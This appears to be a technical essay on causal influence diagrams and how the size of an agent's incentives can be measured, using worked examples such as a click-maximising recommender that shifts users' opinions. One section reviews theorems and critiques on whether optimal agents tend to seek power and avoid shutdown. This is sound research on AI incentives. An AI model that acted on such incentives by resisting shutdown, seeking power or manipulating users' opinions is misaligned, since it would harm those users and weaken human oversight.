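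$$P(\text{VoI} = 0) = n \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k} = n^{\,1-k}$$

With two actions and two states, VoI is zero in half of all models. With three of each, it is zero in one model in nine, and with two actions and ten states, in one in 512. These fractions do not depend on the shape of the payoff distribution or the probabilities of the states. Independence is also a stronger assumption than necessary. For any four different payoffs, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four combinations of action and state, and exactly half of these make one action best in both states.

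The same figures apply to response incentives in this example. If one action is best in every state, always taking it is an optimal policy that does not respond to the state. Otherwise, every optimal policy takes different actions in different states. When payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, value of control (VoC) is almost always present in these models, even though VoI is often absent. An agent that could set the state would pick the one with the highest payoff, and it would gain by doing so unless the best payoff is the same in every state, which has probability zero under such a distribution.

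Real payoffs are seldom this unstructured. Some actions are good in most states, which makes it more likely that one action is best in all of them. Suppose there are two actions and two states, and each payoff is the sum of two normally distributed parts, one shared by both states and one drawn separately for each state. If the parts have equal variance, VoI is zero with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 when there is no shared part. If the shared part accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, the probability rises to about 86 per cent. Zero VoI is also more common when the observation is noisy, because a weak signal may not be enough to change which action is best.

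### Why it works for an instrumental control incentive

ICIs behave more like dependence. An example is the graph $D \to X \to U$ with an extra arrow $D \to U$, which represents a simplified recommender where $D$ is the posts, $X$ is the user's opinion and $U$ is the clicks. Let the opinion be 0 or 1, let $q_d$ be the probability that it is 1 after posts $d$, and let $u(d,x)$ be the expected number of clicks given posts $d$ and opinion $x$.

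Suppose $d^*$ is the optimal choice of posts. Giving the user the opinion that other posts $d$ would have produced, while keeping the posts themselves fixed, changes the expected number of clicks by

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] - \mathbb{E}[U] = (q_d - q_{d^*})\,\big(u(d^*,1) - u(d^*,0)\big)$$

This is zero only if both sets of posts have the same effect on opinion or if opinion has no effect on clicks. Each condition requires two parameters to be equal, so the parameter values that satisfy it form a set with zero volume.

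As with VoI, the optimal posts depend on the parameters through a maximum. But only finitely many sets of posts could be optimal, and for each of them the effect is zero only on a set of parameters with zero volume. So the recommender has an ICI on the user's opinion for almost all parameters. This is also a worked example for one small graph, and it does not prove the result for graphs in general.

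The contrast arises because the same policy may be best with and without an observation, in which case VoI is zero. The ICI definition keeps one optimal policy fixed and changes an input to the utility, so the agent cannot adjust its policy to compensate. An ICI is present in almost every model, but this is less informative than it sounds because the definition requires only a nonzero effect.

For example, suppose the optimal posts produce opinion 1 with probability 0.8 and the alternative posts do so with probability 0.3. Users who see the optimal posts click with probability 0.6 if they hold opinion 1 and 0.5 if they hold opinion 0. The effect through opinion is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ clicks per user. If opinion changed the click rate by only 0.001, the effect would be 0.0005 clicks per user, and the recommender would still have an ICI.

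### What "almost all" leaves out

"Almost all" depends on the distribution the parameters are drawn from. Meek's result holds for any distribution that gives zero probability to every set with zero volume, which includes all smooth distributions. It does not hold for an analyst who thinks there is, say, a 30 per cent chance that opinion has no effect on clicks. For that analyst, there is at least a 30 per cent chance that the recommender has no ICI.

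Exact independence also arises for reasons other than a missing effect. Boeken and colleagues give three: two paths may cancel, a variable may always take the same value, or one variable may be an exact copy of another. They illustrate cancelling paths with a thermostat. Opening a window lets in cold air, but it also causes the thermostat to turn up the heating. If the heating exactly offsets the cold air, opening the window has no net effect on the room's temperature. Randomly drawn parameters would almost never produce this balance, but a thermostat is designed to produce it. Engineered systems often contain controllers and exact copies, so an argument from random parameters is weaker for them than for untuned systems.

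Even where an effect is certain to be nonzero, it may be negligible. Meek himself thought that the interesting questions for anyone learning a graph from data concerned near violations of faithfulness. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common these are. They studied linear models with normally distributed noise, where each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. In a graph with arrows $X_1 \to X_2$, $X_2 \to X_3$ and $X_1 \to X_3$, the covariance of the first and last variables is

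$$\mathrm{cov}(X_1, X_3) = a_{13} + a_{12}\,a_{23}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight on the arrow from $X_i$ to $X_j$. The covariance is zero on a curved surface inside the cube of possible weights. The surface has no volume, but the models close to it do, and in these the two paths nearly cancel.

Uhler and her co-authors call a model strongly faithful at a threshold $\lambda$ if any two variables that are d-connected given a set of other variables have a partial correlation given that set larger than $\lambda$ in absolute value. They generated random graphs of ten variables, with an average of two neighbours per variable, and drew the weights uniformly. Nearly all the models failed the test at a threshold of 0.1, about 90% failed at 0.01 and about 70% failed at 0.001.

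These shares overstate how often any particular dependence is negligible, because a model fails if even one correlation is small. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible conditioning sets, so a model may have to pass more than 11,000 tests. In a graph with one arrow and a uniformly distributed weight, the correlation is below 0.1 in about a tenth of models. An incentive usually depends on a few paths, so the smaller graph often gives a better estimate of how often it is negligible.

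The structure of the graph also matters. Uhler and colleagues prove that in a tree with $p$ variables, the share of models that fail is at least

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^{p-1}$$

For ten variables and a threshold of 0.1, this bound is 61 per cent. If the arrows form a single ring, ignoring their directions, the bound is 99 per cent, because two routes between the same variables can offset each other. When the simulations excluded weights close to zero, far fewer trees failed, but the results hardly changed for graphs with many small rings, so strong individual effects do not guarantee a strong total effect.

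The frequency of near violations also depends on the distribution of the weights. Every surface where a correlation vanishes passes through the point where all weights are zero, so a distribution that favours small weights would produce more near violations than the uniform one, and one that favours large weights would produce fewer.

A similar calculation is possible for the ICI. Suppose there are two sets of posts, and one earns such a large bonus of direct clicks that it is always optimal. Suppose also that the two opinion probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as are the two amounts that opinion can add to the optimal posts' clicks. The effect through opinion can be as large as 1 and is almost never zero, but it is smaller than 0.1 in about 62 per cent of models and smaller than 0.01 in about 15 per cent.

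### Counting over utility functions

Another group of results, about power, keeps the environment fixed and varies only what the agent wants. Power is roughly an agent's ability to bring about a range of outcomes. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued informally that some goals, such as survival and resources, would be useful for almost any final goal. If so, one could predict some of an agent's incentives without knowing its utility function.

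Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave the first formal theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current one and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. Optimal policies "tend to" take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions (*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Turner and his co-authors prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. If the agent maximises its average reward over time, most reward functions also make it optimal to head towards larger sets of possible final states. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

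Here "most" means a majority of the ways of reassigning rewards to states. Suppose an agent can shut down now, which leads to one final state, or stay on and later choose among three others. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutting down earns the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18, or three-quarters. If staying on gives a choice of $m$ final states, the share is $m/(m+1)$.

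The 2021 theorems guarantee a share of at least half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three-quarters for avoiding one particular final state in a toy environment, showing that more symmetry can strengthen the tendency. The paper also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

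These shares are not probabilities that a real system will seek power. Developers do not choose a reward function by shuffling rewards among states, and a theorem about optimal policies does not by itself describe trained policies. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that the existing theorems rest on fairly specific assumptions about goals and environments. In particular, they assume that the agent maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards received at separate times.

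Dmitri Gallow questions the premise in his 2024 paper on instrumental divergence. He accepts that some goals are useful for a wide range of ends, but does not find that power is one of them. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Gallow shows that few goals are convergent under three constraints on what one may assume about an agent's desires, so one cannot show that agents will seek power in any problematic sense without assuming more about what they are like and what they want. The 2026 paper agrees, and suggests that these further assumptions may include technical ones about a system's architecture.

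Gallow also warns against defining power in a way that guarantees it is useful. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, the conclusion that power is useful is true but uninteresting.

### What Tarsney's random agents prefer

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the idea while assuming less than Turner et al. His agents maximise expected utility in finite decision trees with at least three possible outcomes. Their utility functions are drawn at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes does not change how probable a utility function is, every region of possible utility functions has some chance of occurring, and the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

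At each position in a tree, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) by adopting a strategy. Tarsney compares the power of two positions, A and B, in four ways.

| A gives more power than B if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| A's lotteries include all of B's and some others | is more likely to choose A |
| B's lotteries all lie in the interior of A's set, so that A extends them in every direction | almost certainly chooses A |
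| A's lotteries would include all of B's and some others after a relabelling of outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
| B's lotteries would all lie in the interior of A's set after a relabelling of outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

The first two results are simple, as Tarsney concedes, but they cover some of the familiar examples. An agent that survives could still do nothing, so it has the one lottery it would have had if destroyed, plus others. Free information works the same way. In the first row the agent might not gain at all, while in the second it gains strictly and would accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

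The earlier calculation about VoI gives example frequencies. Suppose each combination of action and state leads to a different outcome, and no two outcomes have the same utility. With two actions and two states, information is valuable to half of Tarsney's random agents. The other half are indifferent and choose to get it half the time, so a random agent gets the information with probability 3/4. With three actions and three states, the probability is 17/18. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future work because most of them require a more specific distribution over utility functions than his conditions supply.

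Relabelling lets one compare positions whose lotteries concern different outcomes, but an extra option may then not make a random agent more likely to choose a position. In one of Tarsney's examples, position B offers a single lottery that gives the first outcome probability 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/6. Position A offers two lotteries. One swaps B's first two probabilities, and the other shifts even more probability from the first outcome to the second. A has more power in the sense of the third row, but a random agent is equally likely to choose either position, because an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second chooses B and one with the opposite preference chooses A.

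Many pairs of positions have no ranking, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict the choices of every population of random agents. His proof compares the power to remove one outcome from an even lottery with the power to triple one outcome's weight. With ten outcomes, an agent satisfied with all but one is certain of a utility of 1 if it removes the bad outcome, but has an expected utility of only 11/12 if it triples the weight of a good one. An agent that wants exactly one of the ten gets 1/4 by tripling its weight and only 1/9 by removing another. Most agents will therefore choose removal in a population that is easy to please and tripling in one that is hard to please, so predicting the choice requires some knowledge of how the utility functions are distributed.

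Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the results would be more informative about an AI agent with a good chance of overwhelming power than about one among many competitors, for whom seeking power carries large risks and other serious drawbacks. He does not calculate how often an agent would seek power despite these drawbacks when success is unlikely. He also does not claim that the goals of actual AI agents will resemble random ones, since training could give them values that predictably make them averse to power.

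## What structure alone can say about size

Even when an agent certainly has an incentive, the graph leaves its size open. Take any SCIM and multiply every utility by a positive constant $c$, as if a recommender's designers awarded ten points for each click instead of one. The arrows stay where they are. Every policy now earns $c$ times its old expected utility, so the same policies are optimal. But VoI, VoC and the effect behind an ICI are all differences between two expected utilities, and each of them grows by the same factor:

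$$\text{VoI} \to c\cdot\text{VoI}, \qquad \text{VoC} \to c\cdot\text{VoC}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] - \mathbb{E}[U] \;\to\; c\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] - \mathbb{E}[U]\big)$$

If a graph admits value of information (VoI) for a variable, the variable has a VoI of 0.001 in one model with that graph and 1,000 in another. Response incentives are the only exception to this argument, because they concern changes in the decision.

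The graph does not fix the relative sizes of incentives even within one agent, so agreeing on a unit of utility, which is already hard across agents, would not solve the problem. Suppose an agent predicts the winners of two unrelated matches in a single decision and has a separate utility node for each prediction. Multiplying the reward for the second match by 100 changes neither the graph nor the best predictions, but it makes learning the second result in advance worth 100 times as much. The value of learning the first result does not change.

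### An order without numbers

Structure can still show that observing one variable is worth at least as much as observing another. Suppose an agent observes some variables $O$ and could also observe either $X$ or $Y$, neither of which is downstream of its decision. Suppose also that the graph d-separates $Y$ from utility given $X$, the decision and $O$. Then, in every model with that graph, observing $Y$ is worth no more than observing $X$.

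The proof is that an agent with $X$ can imitate an agent with $Y$. After seeing $x$ and $o$, it draws a made-up value of $Y$ from the distribution $P(y \mid x, o)$ and does whatever the other agent would have done on seeing that value. Once $X$, $O$ and the decision are known, the real $Y$ carries no further information about utility, so the made-up one serves just as well. In symbols, a policy $\pi$ that uses $Y$ has the expected utility

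$$\sum_{o,x} P(o,x) \sum_d \Big[\sum_y P(y \mid x,o)\,\pi(d \mid y,o)\Big]\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid x,o,d]$$

and the part in square brackets is itself a policy that uses only $X$ and $O$. The best policy with $X$ must do at least as well. Both VoIs subtract the same baseline, the best expected utility with $O$ alone, so $\text{VoI}(Y) \le \text{VoI}(X)$.

If the grade predictor observes none of the variables on the chain from race to grade, then

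$$\text{VoI(race)} \le \text{VoI(high school)} \le \text{VoI(education)} \le \text{VoI(grade)}$$

The inequalities don't limit how much the variables can differ in value. If race varies and each later variable copies the one before it, all four are worth the same. If race has little effect on which school a student attends, race may be worth nothing while the grade is worth a great deal.

This imitation argument is one direction of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on comparing sources of evidence (*Comparison of Experiments*, 1951). A signal $Y$ is a garbling of a signal $X$ if someone could produce $Y$ from $X$ by adding noise unrelated to the state of the world. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the theorem makes three conditions equivalent: $Y$ is a garbling of $X$; every decision strategy achievable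 with $Y$ is also achievable with $X$; and every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior and any losses, likes $X$ at least as well as $Y$. One can always generate a garbling so that it is independent of the state given the original signal, a step that *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses in its proof. A causal graph can establish that independence through d-separation, without any numbers.

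Conversely, Blackwell's theorem implies that if $Y$ is not a garbling of $X$, some decision-maker would do better with $Y$ than with $X$. In many pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other, so which is worth more depends on the decision problem.

### Poh and Horvitz's dominance relations

Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, used the structure of influence diagrams to order variables by their expected value of perfect information, the most a decision-maker would pay to learn a variable exactly. This value equals the gain in expected utility from learning the variable only if the decision-maker is risk-neutral, but the order holds either way. Poh and Horvitz prove that a variable is worth nothing if it is independent of utility given the decision. They also prove that $Y$ is worth no more than $X$ if $Y$ is independent of utility given $X$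 and neither is downstream of the decision. Both results extend to sets of variables. In a chain of variables leading to utility, a variable farther from utility is therefore never worth more than a closer one. In a general diagram, the analyst has to check d-separation rather than count arrows.

To rank the variables, the analyst compares each one with its neighbours further along the arrows, including those on the far side of a decision. If a neighbour d-separates the variable from utility, the neighbour ranks at least as high. Chaining these comparisons gives the rest of the order. In one example with seven variables, the procedure ranks four pairs directly and two more by chaining. The other 15 of the 21 pairs remain unranked.

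The rule for worthless variables recovers some of the rankings that the comparison of neighbours misses. In the earlier example, either a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Suppose a householder must decide whether to call the police and cares only about burglars. News of an earthquake is worthless on its own, so it cannot be worth more than hearing the alarm. The comparison of neighbours misses this ranking because the alarm is a collider. But news of an earthquake may be valuable if the householder has already heard the alarm, so any ranking applies only to a given set of existing observations.

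A further limit is that the variables must not be downstream of the decision. Poh and Horvitz meet this requirement by rewriting the diagram in a form due to Howard. For example, if posts affect a user's opinion, the analyst adds a variable that records how this user would respond to each possible set of posts, and makes the opinion a fixed function of that variable and the posts. The analyst then asks about the value of knowing the user's dispositions, which the posts do not change.

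An order becomes more useful once the analyst knows one of the values, because that value is an upper bound on the values ranked below it and a lower bound on those ranked above it. *Incremental computation of the value of perfect information in stepwise-decomposable influence diagrams* gives the example of an oil prospector deciding whether to drill. For the prospector, the value of knowing the state of the market is an upper bound on the value of any forecast of it. Poh and Horvitz point out that if $X$ is worth at least as much as $Y$ and costs less to learn, $X$ is the better purchase.

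Similar reasoning ranks some control incentives. If race has no parents and high school is its only child, controlling high school is worth at least as much as controlling race, because the agent can give high school whatever value it would have had under the best choice of race. ICIs are the same size at every link of a chain, even though information can fade along it. Suppose posts affect a user's mood, mood affects opinion, and opinion affects clicks, with no other route from posts to opinion or from mood to clicks. Giving the user the mood that other posts would have produced also gives them the opinion those posts would have produced, so the effect on clicks through mood equals the effect through opinion.

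### A noisy signal

A small example shows how much VoI can vary on one graph. An agent can act or abstain. Acting gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, and abstaining gives 0. Before deciding, the agent sees a signal of whether acting would give +1, and the signal is correct with probability $q \ge 0.5$.

Without the signal, acting has an expected utility of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so the agent abstains and gets 0. With it, the agent considers acting only after a favourable signal. A favourable signal is right with probability $0.3q$ and wrong with probability $0.7(1-q)$, so a policy of acting whenever the signal is favourable earns

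$$0.3q - 0.7(1-q) = q - 0.7$$

If $q < 0.7$, the agent ignores the signal and abstains, so VoI is zero. For $q \ge 0.7$, VoI is $q - 0.7$.

| Accuracy $q$ | Probability that acting pays, after a favourable signal | VoI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.3 |

The signal changes the agent's beliefs at every accuracy above 0.5, but acting is worthwhile only if the probability of success exceeds 0.5. At $q = 0.7$, the correlation between the signal and the state is about 0.37, well above the thresholds that Uhler and colleagues used for near-independence, yet VoI is still zero.

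### The first small amount of information

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz asked in 1984 what the first small amount of information is worth. They measured the amount by a parameter $\theta$, with $\theta = 0$ meaning no information, and gave conditions under which the value of information has a slope of zero at that point. Under these conditions, the slope must increase somewhere if information is ever worth anything. Value would rise slowly at first and faster later, the reverse of the diminishing returns that economists usually expect. As a result, nobody buys small quantities of information at a constant price per unit.

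*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out three conditions: there are finitely many states and signals; the probability of each signal in each state is differentiable in $\theta$ at zero; and some optimal policy varies continuously with $\theta$ near zero and, at zero, takes the same action whatever the signal.

The slope vanishes because the agent gains only when its action and its beliefs shift together, and the gain is the product of these two small changes. If the agent's action is nearly the same after every signal, a little more information changes how likely each signal is, but this hardly matters. Suppose an agent must estimate a variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and loses the square of its error. If a signal is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta$, the best estimates are $\tfrac12 + \theta$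 and $\tfrac12 - \theta$, and VoI is $\theta^2$. A signal that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a perfect one.

In the noisy-signal example, VoI stays at exactly zero for a while, which is a stronger property than a zero slope. Whitmeyer (2024) explains why in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When there are finitely many actions and each is best for some beliefs, the beliefs that favour a given action form a solid region. If the agent's beliefs start inside such a region, information that moves them only slightly cannot change the agent's action.

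The conditions can fail, and Chade and Schlee give several examples, including an agent that starts out indifferent between two actions. The agent in the noisy-signal example would be indifferent if acting were as likely to produce a gain as a loss. VoI would then be $q - 0.5$, which rises as soon as $q$ exceeds 0.5. In that case, no optimal policy is both continuous in $\theta$ and the same for every signal at $\theta = 0$.

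Another example, adapted to the same decision with the prior back at 0.3, is a rare but conclusive test result. The test detects a fraction $r$ of the cases where acting would be the better choice and never gives a false alarm. The agent acts on a detection and abstains otherwise, so VoI is $0.3r$, which also rises as soon as $r$ exceeds zero. Even when $r$ is tiny, a detection raises the agent's probability that acting is better from 30 per cent to 100 per cent, so its policy is not close to one that ignores the result.

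With $r = 0.1$ this test is worth 0.03, while the signal that is right 70 per cent of the time is worth nothing. If the prior is 0.5 instead, the order reverses, with the signal worth 0.2 and the test 0.05. Neither is a garbling of the other. Both diagrams have one arrow from the state to the evidence and one from the evidence to the decision, so no structural rule can rank the test against the signal.

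Chade and Schlee extended the theorem to infinitely many states and signals, where it needs stronger assumptions about how smoothly the signals' distributions change. Some well-known economic models do not meet these assumptions. They measure the quantity of information by, in effect, the number of normally distributed observations. The first few observations separate the states too quickly, and even a small amount of information has positive marginal value.

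De Lara and Gilotte (2007) later gave a condition on the information alone in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*. They define a measure of how fast information increases from none. If this rate is zero, the first increment of information has no marginal value for any decision-maker, while a positive rate means that, under general assumptions, it has marginal value for someone.

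Radner and Stiglitz acknowledged that how one measures the amount of information also matters. Chade and Schlee show that relabelling the units does not remove the difficulty, because the cost of information changes with the units. Whitmeyer instead measures information by how far it is expected to move beliefs, for instance by the reduction in entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty). For each amount, he lets the agent have whichever signal is best for its decision. The value of information then shows no increasing returns, and the first increment always has positive marginal value. If an adversary picks the worst signal of each amount instead, and there are finitely many states and actions, small amounts are worthless from almost any starting belief.

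An agent's incentive to use weak evidence depends on how the information is distributed across cases. If a weak correlation is spread evenly over all cases, the agent may have no reason to use the variable, but it does have a reason if the same small amount of information is concentrated in a few decisive cases.

### A ceiling on the value of information

Weak dependence does at least limit how large VoI can be. Suppose the agent has no other observations, and let $d_x$ be the action it takes after observing $X = x$. Let $V_0$ be the best expected utility without observing $X$, and let $R$ be the range of utility, its highest possible value minus its lowest. The total variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Then

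$$\begin{aligned}
\text{VoI} &= \sum_x P(x)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid x, d_x] - V_0\big) \\
&\le \sum_x P(x)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid x, d_x] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid d_x]\big) \\
&\le R \sum_x P(x)\;\mathrm{TV}\big(P(U \mid x, d_x),\; P(U \mid d_x)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows because $V_0$ is the best the agent can do without the observation, so it is at least the expected utility of always taking $d_x$. The third uses the standard fact that expected utility under two distributions can differ by at most the range of utility times the distance between them. VoI is therefore at most the range of utility times the expected distance between the outcome distributions with and without the observation, both taken at the action chosen after observing.

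In the noisy-signal example the range is 2. At $q = 0.8$ the agent acts after a favourable signal, which occurs with probability 0.38 and raises the probability of success from 0.3 to about 0.63. After an unfavourable signal it abstains and gets 0 for certain, so that case adds nothing to the distance. The ceiling is $2 \times 0.38 \times 0.33$, or about 0.25, and the true value is 0.1. The true value can also equal the ceiling. If an agent bets on a fair coin for +1 or −1, seeing the coin first is worth 1, and the ceiling is also 1.

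An analyst who does not know which actions the agent will choose can instead use the expected distance between the agent's beliefs about the state before and after the signal. This gives a looser upper bound on the signal's value, but the bound holds for every set of payoffs with the same range. With a prior of 0.3 and a signal that is right 55 per cent of the time, the expected distance is 0.042. If payoffs span two units, the signal is worth at most 0.084 in any decision that depends on this state.

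*Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) proves a related result for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It finds the smallest upper bound on how much the value of any such game can differ between two information structures, and computes that bound from garblings of the two structures.

There is no matching lower bound, since VoI can be zero however strong the dependence is. An ICI is easier to bound from below when the decision affects utility through a single two-valued variable. The effect is then the product of the strengths of two links, as in the earlier formula for the recommender, so two strong links guarantee a large effect. All these bounds require at least rough numbers, which the graph does not provide.

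### Signs on the arrows

A graph with signs on its arrows gives more information than a bare graph but less than a full set of numbers. Michael Wellman developed qualitative probabilistic networks, in which an arrow carries a plus if higher values of the parent make higher values of the child more likely, whatever values the child's other parents take. A minus means the opposite, a zero means no effect, and a question mark means the direction is unknown or varies. Signs along a path are multiplied, so two minuses make a plus. Parallel paths with the same sign keep that sign when combined, but a plus and a minus make a question mark.

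Signs can show what an agent will do, as well as which variables it might affect. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* uses them to find a decision's overall influence on expected utility, and so to discard plans that cannot be best. Suppose more emotional posts directly attract clicks and also strengthen a user's opinions, and that users with stronger opinions click more. Every path from the decision to utility is then positive, so the most emotional posts are optimal, whatever the size of the effects. The ICI criterion does not distinguish helpful from harmful effects through opinion, but the signs show that the shift in opinion can only add clicks here.

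Causal graphs do not show the size of an incentive. In the noisy-signal example, the arrow from state to signal is positive for every accuracy above 0.5, but the value of information (VoI) can be anything from 0 to 0.3.

When paths have opposing effects, their signs don't determine even the direction of the total effect. Suppose emotional posts attract clicks directly but also worsen the user's opinion of the service, which reduces clicks. If the direct gain is 0.10 clicks per user and the loss through opinion is 0.05, the recommender should show emotional posts. If the loss is 0.15, it should not, even though the signs are the same in both cases. *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Liu and Wellman, 1998) describes the same problem in the decision whether to accept a flu shot, where two opposing paths leave the answer ambiguous.

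A more detailed set of signs can resolve some conflicts. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* proposes one that, as *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* describes it, separates strong influences from weak ones. A strong positive influence can then outweigh a weak negative one, but two strong influences in opposite directions still leave the combined sign unknown. Liu and Wellman instead use numerical probabilities where the signs conflict, and only as many as the question requires. An analyst can therefore use a conflict to decide which effects to measure first. Liu and Wellman also show that, in the worst case, resolving a conflict may be no easier than solving the whole model numerically.

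## Computing the size of an incentive in a specified model

An analyst who knows every function and probability in a SCIM can compute how large an incentive is, not just whether the graph permits it. The arithmetic is easy in small models because each definition already compares two numbers. But different definitions compare different numbers, so which of two agents has the stronger incentive can depend on the definition used.

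### Six candidate measures

In the table, $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, $\pi'$ is another policy to compare it with, $X_\pi$ is the value of $X$ when the agent follows $\pi$, and $\delta$ is a distance between two values of $X$.

| Measure | Formula | Unit | Question it answers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoI | $V^{*}_{X\to D}-V^{*}_{X\not\to D}$ | utility | How much more could the agent earn if it observed $X$? | proposed as a quantity |
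| VoC | $\max_{\pi,g}\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_g]-\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$ | utility | How much more could it earn if it could also set $X$? | proposed as a quantity |
| ICI effect | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}]$ | utility | How much would it lose if $X$ turned out as it would have under decision $d$? | read off a yes-or-no definition |
| Response | $P(D_x\neq D)$ | probability | How often would the decision change if something set $X$ to $x$? | read off a yes-or-no definition |
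| Impact | $\mathbb{E}[\delta(X_{\pi^*},X_{\pi'})]$ | the unit of $\delta$ | How far does the agent move $X$ from where $\pi'$ would leave it? | proposed as a distance with a threshold |
| Intent | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{X_{\pi^*}}]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$ | none | If $X$ were sure to turn out as it does under $\pi^*$, would $\pi'$ be at least as good? | yes or no only |

Decision analysts used value of information (VoI) and value of control (VoC) as quantities before researchers on AI incentives turned them into yes-or-no tests by asking whether they exceed zero. Everitt and colleagues still describe VoI as a way to quantify how useful it is for Mr Jones to know the weather, and add that the measure makes sense only if he adapts his watering to what he knows.

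Both measures can be large even for things the agent cannot influence, so Carey and colleagues thought these measures overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy. They introduced the forerunner of the ICI for this reason.

The ICI effect is what Judea Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that passes through a particular intermediate variable. Pearl treats this effect as a number, but the presence of an ICI depends only on whether that number differs from zero. Its size is an obvious candidate for measuring the strength of the incentive, but Everitt and colleagues leave quantifying an agent's degree of influence to future work.

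Later uses of the ICI can also be binary. *MONA* (2025) proposes a training method that optimises each step separately and relies on an overseer's approval for foresight. Its main theorem about incentives lists the variables on which an agent has an ICI. For an ordinary reinforcement learner these include all later states and rewards, while for a MONA agent they include only those of the current step. In the theorem's wording, the agent "has" these incentives, but the proof uses the graphical criterion, which shows only that the graph admits them. This problem does not affect the half of the theorem that rules incentives out.

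A natural measure of the size of a response incentive comes from research on fairness. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to race if changing an applicant's race would not change the probability of any decision about that applicant. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this condition exactly when race has a response incentive. The amount by which changing the applicant's race would change a decision's probability measures how strongly the decision responds to race.

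That difference can be large even when the information is worth very little. In the noisy-signal example from the previous section, the agent ignores the signal until its accuracy reaches 0.7. Just above that accuracy, the agent acts with probability 0.7 in the good state and 0.3 in the bad one. Its response to the state therefore jumps from 0 to 0.4, even though the signal is still worth almost nothing.

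Impact covers side effects as well as useful effects. Carey defines an impact incentive on $X$ as present when every optimal policy moves $X$, on average, more than some threshold away from where a baseline policy would leave it. A graph admits one if and only if $X$ and some utility are both downstream of the decision, even if they are on separate paths. The utility must be downstream because otherwise every policy is optimal, including the baseline.

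Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He has a large impact on the car, but the ICI effect through it is zero because the state of the car does not affect his utility.

### One recommender with three sets of numbers

Suppose a recommender can show a user mild posts ($D=0$) or provocative ones ($D=1$). The user comes to hold a strong opinion ($O=1$) with probability 0.6 after provocative posts and 0.1 after mild ones. Utility is

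$$U = aD + bO$$

where $a$ is the direct gain from provocative posts and $b$ is the gain from a strong opinion. The graph is the same in all three cases below, and so is the optimal decision, which is to show provocative posts.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gain $a$ | −0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gain from opinion $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Expected utility of provocative posts | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.0006 |
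| Expected utility of mild posts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| ICI effect through opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| VoC of opinion | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| Impact on opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intent to influence opinion | yes | no | no |
| Choice if the objective ignores the influence on opinion | mild | provocative | provocative |

To find the ICI effect, we keep the provocative posts but give the user the opinion that mild posts would have produced. The probability of a strong opinion falls by 0.5, so utility falls by $0.5b$.

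VoC is the utility the recommender would gain if it could set the opinion itself. It would then give everyone a strong opinion and show provocative posts only if they raised its utility directly, for a total utility of $\max(a,0)+b$. In Case A, it would switch to mild posts and its utility would rise from 0.4 to 1, so VoC is 0.6. In Case B, it would keep showing provocative posts and its utility would rise from 2.6 to 3, so VoC is 0.4.

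Impact here is the change in the probability of a strong opinion, with mild posts as the baseline. It does not depend on $a$ or $b$ as long as provocative posts remain optimal.

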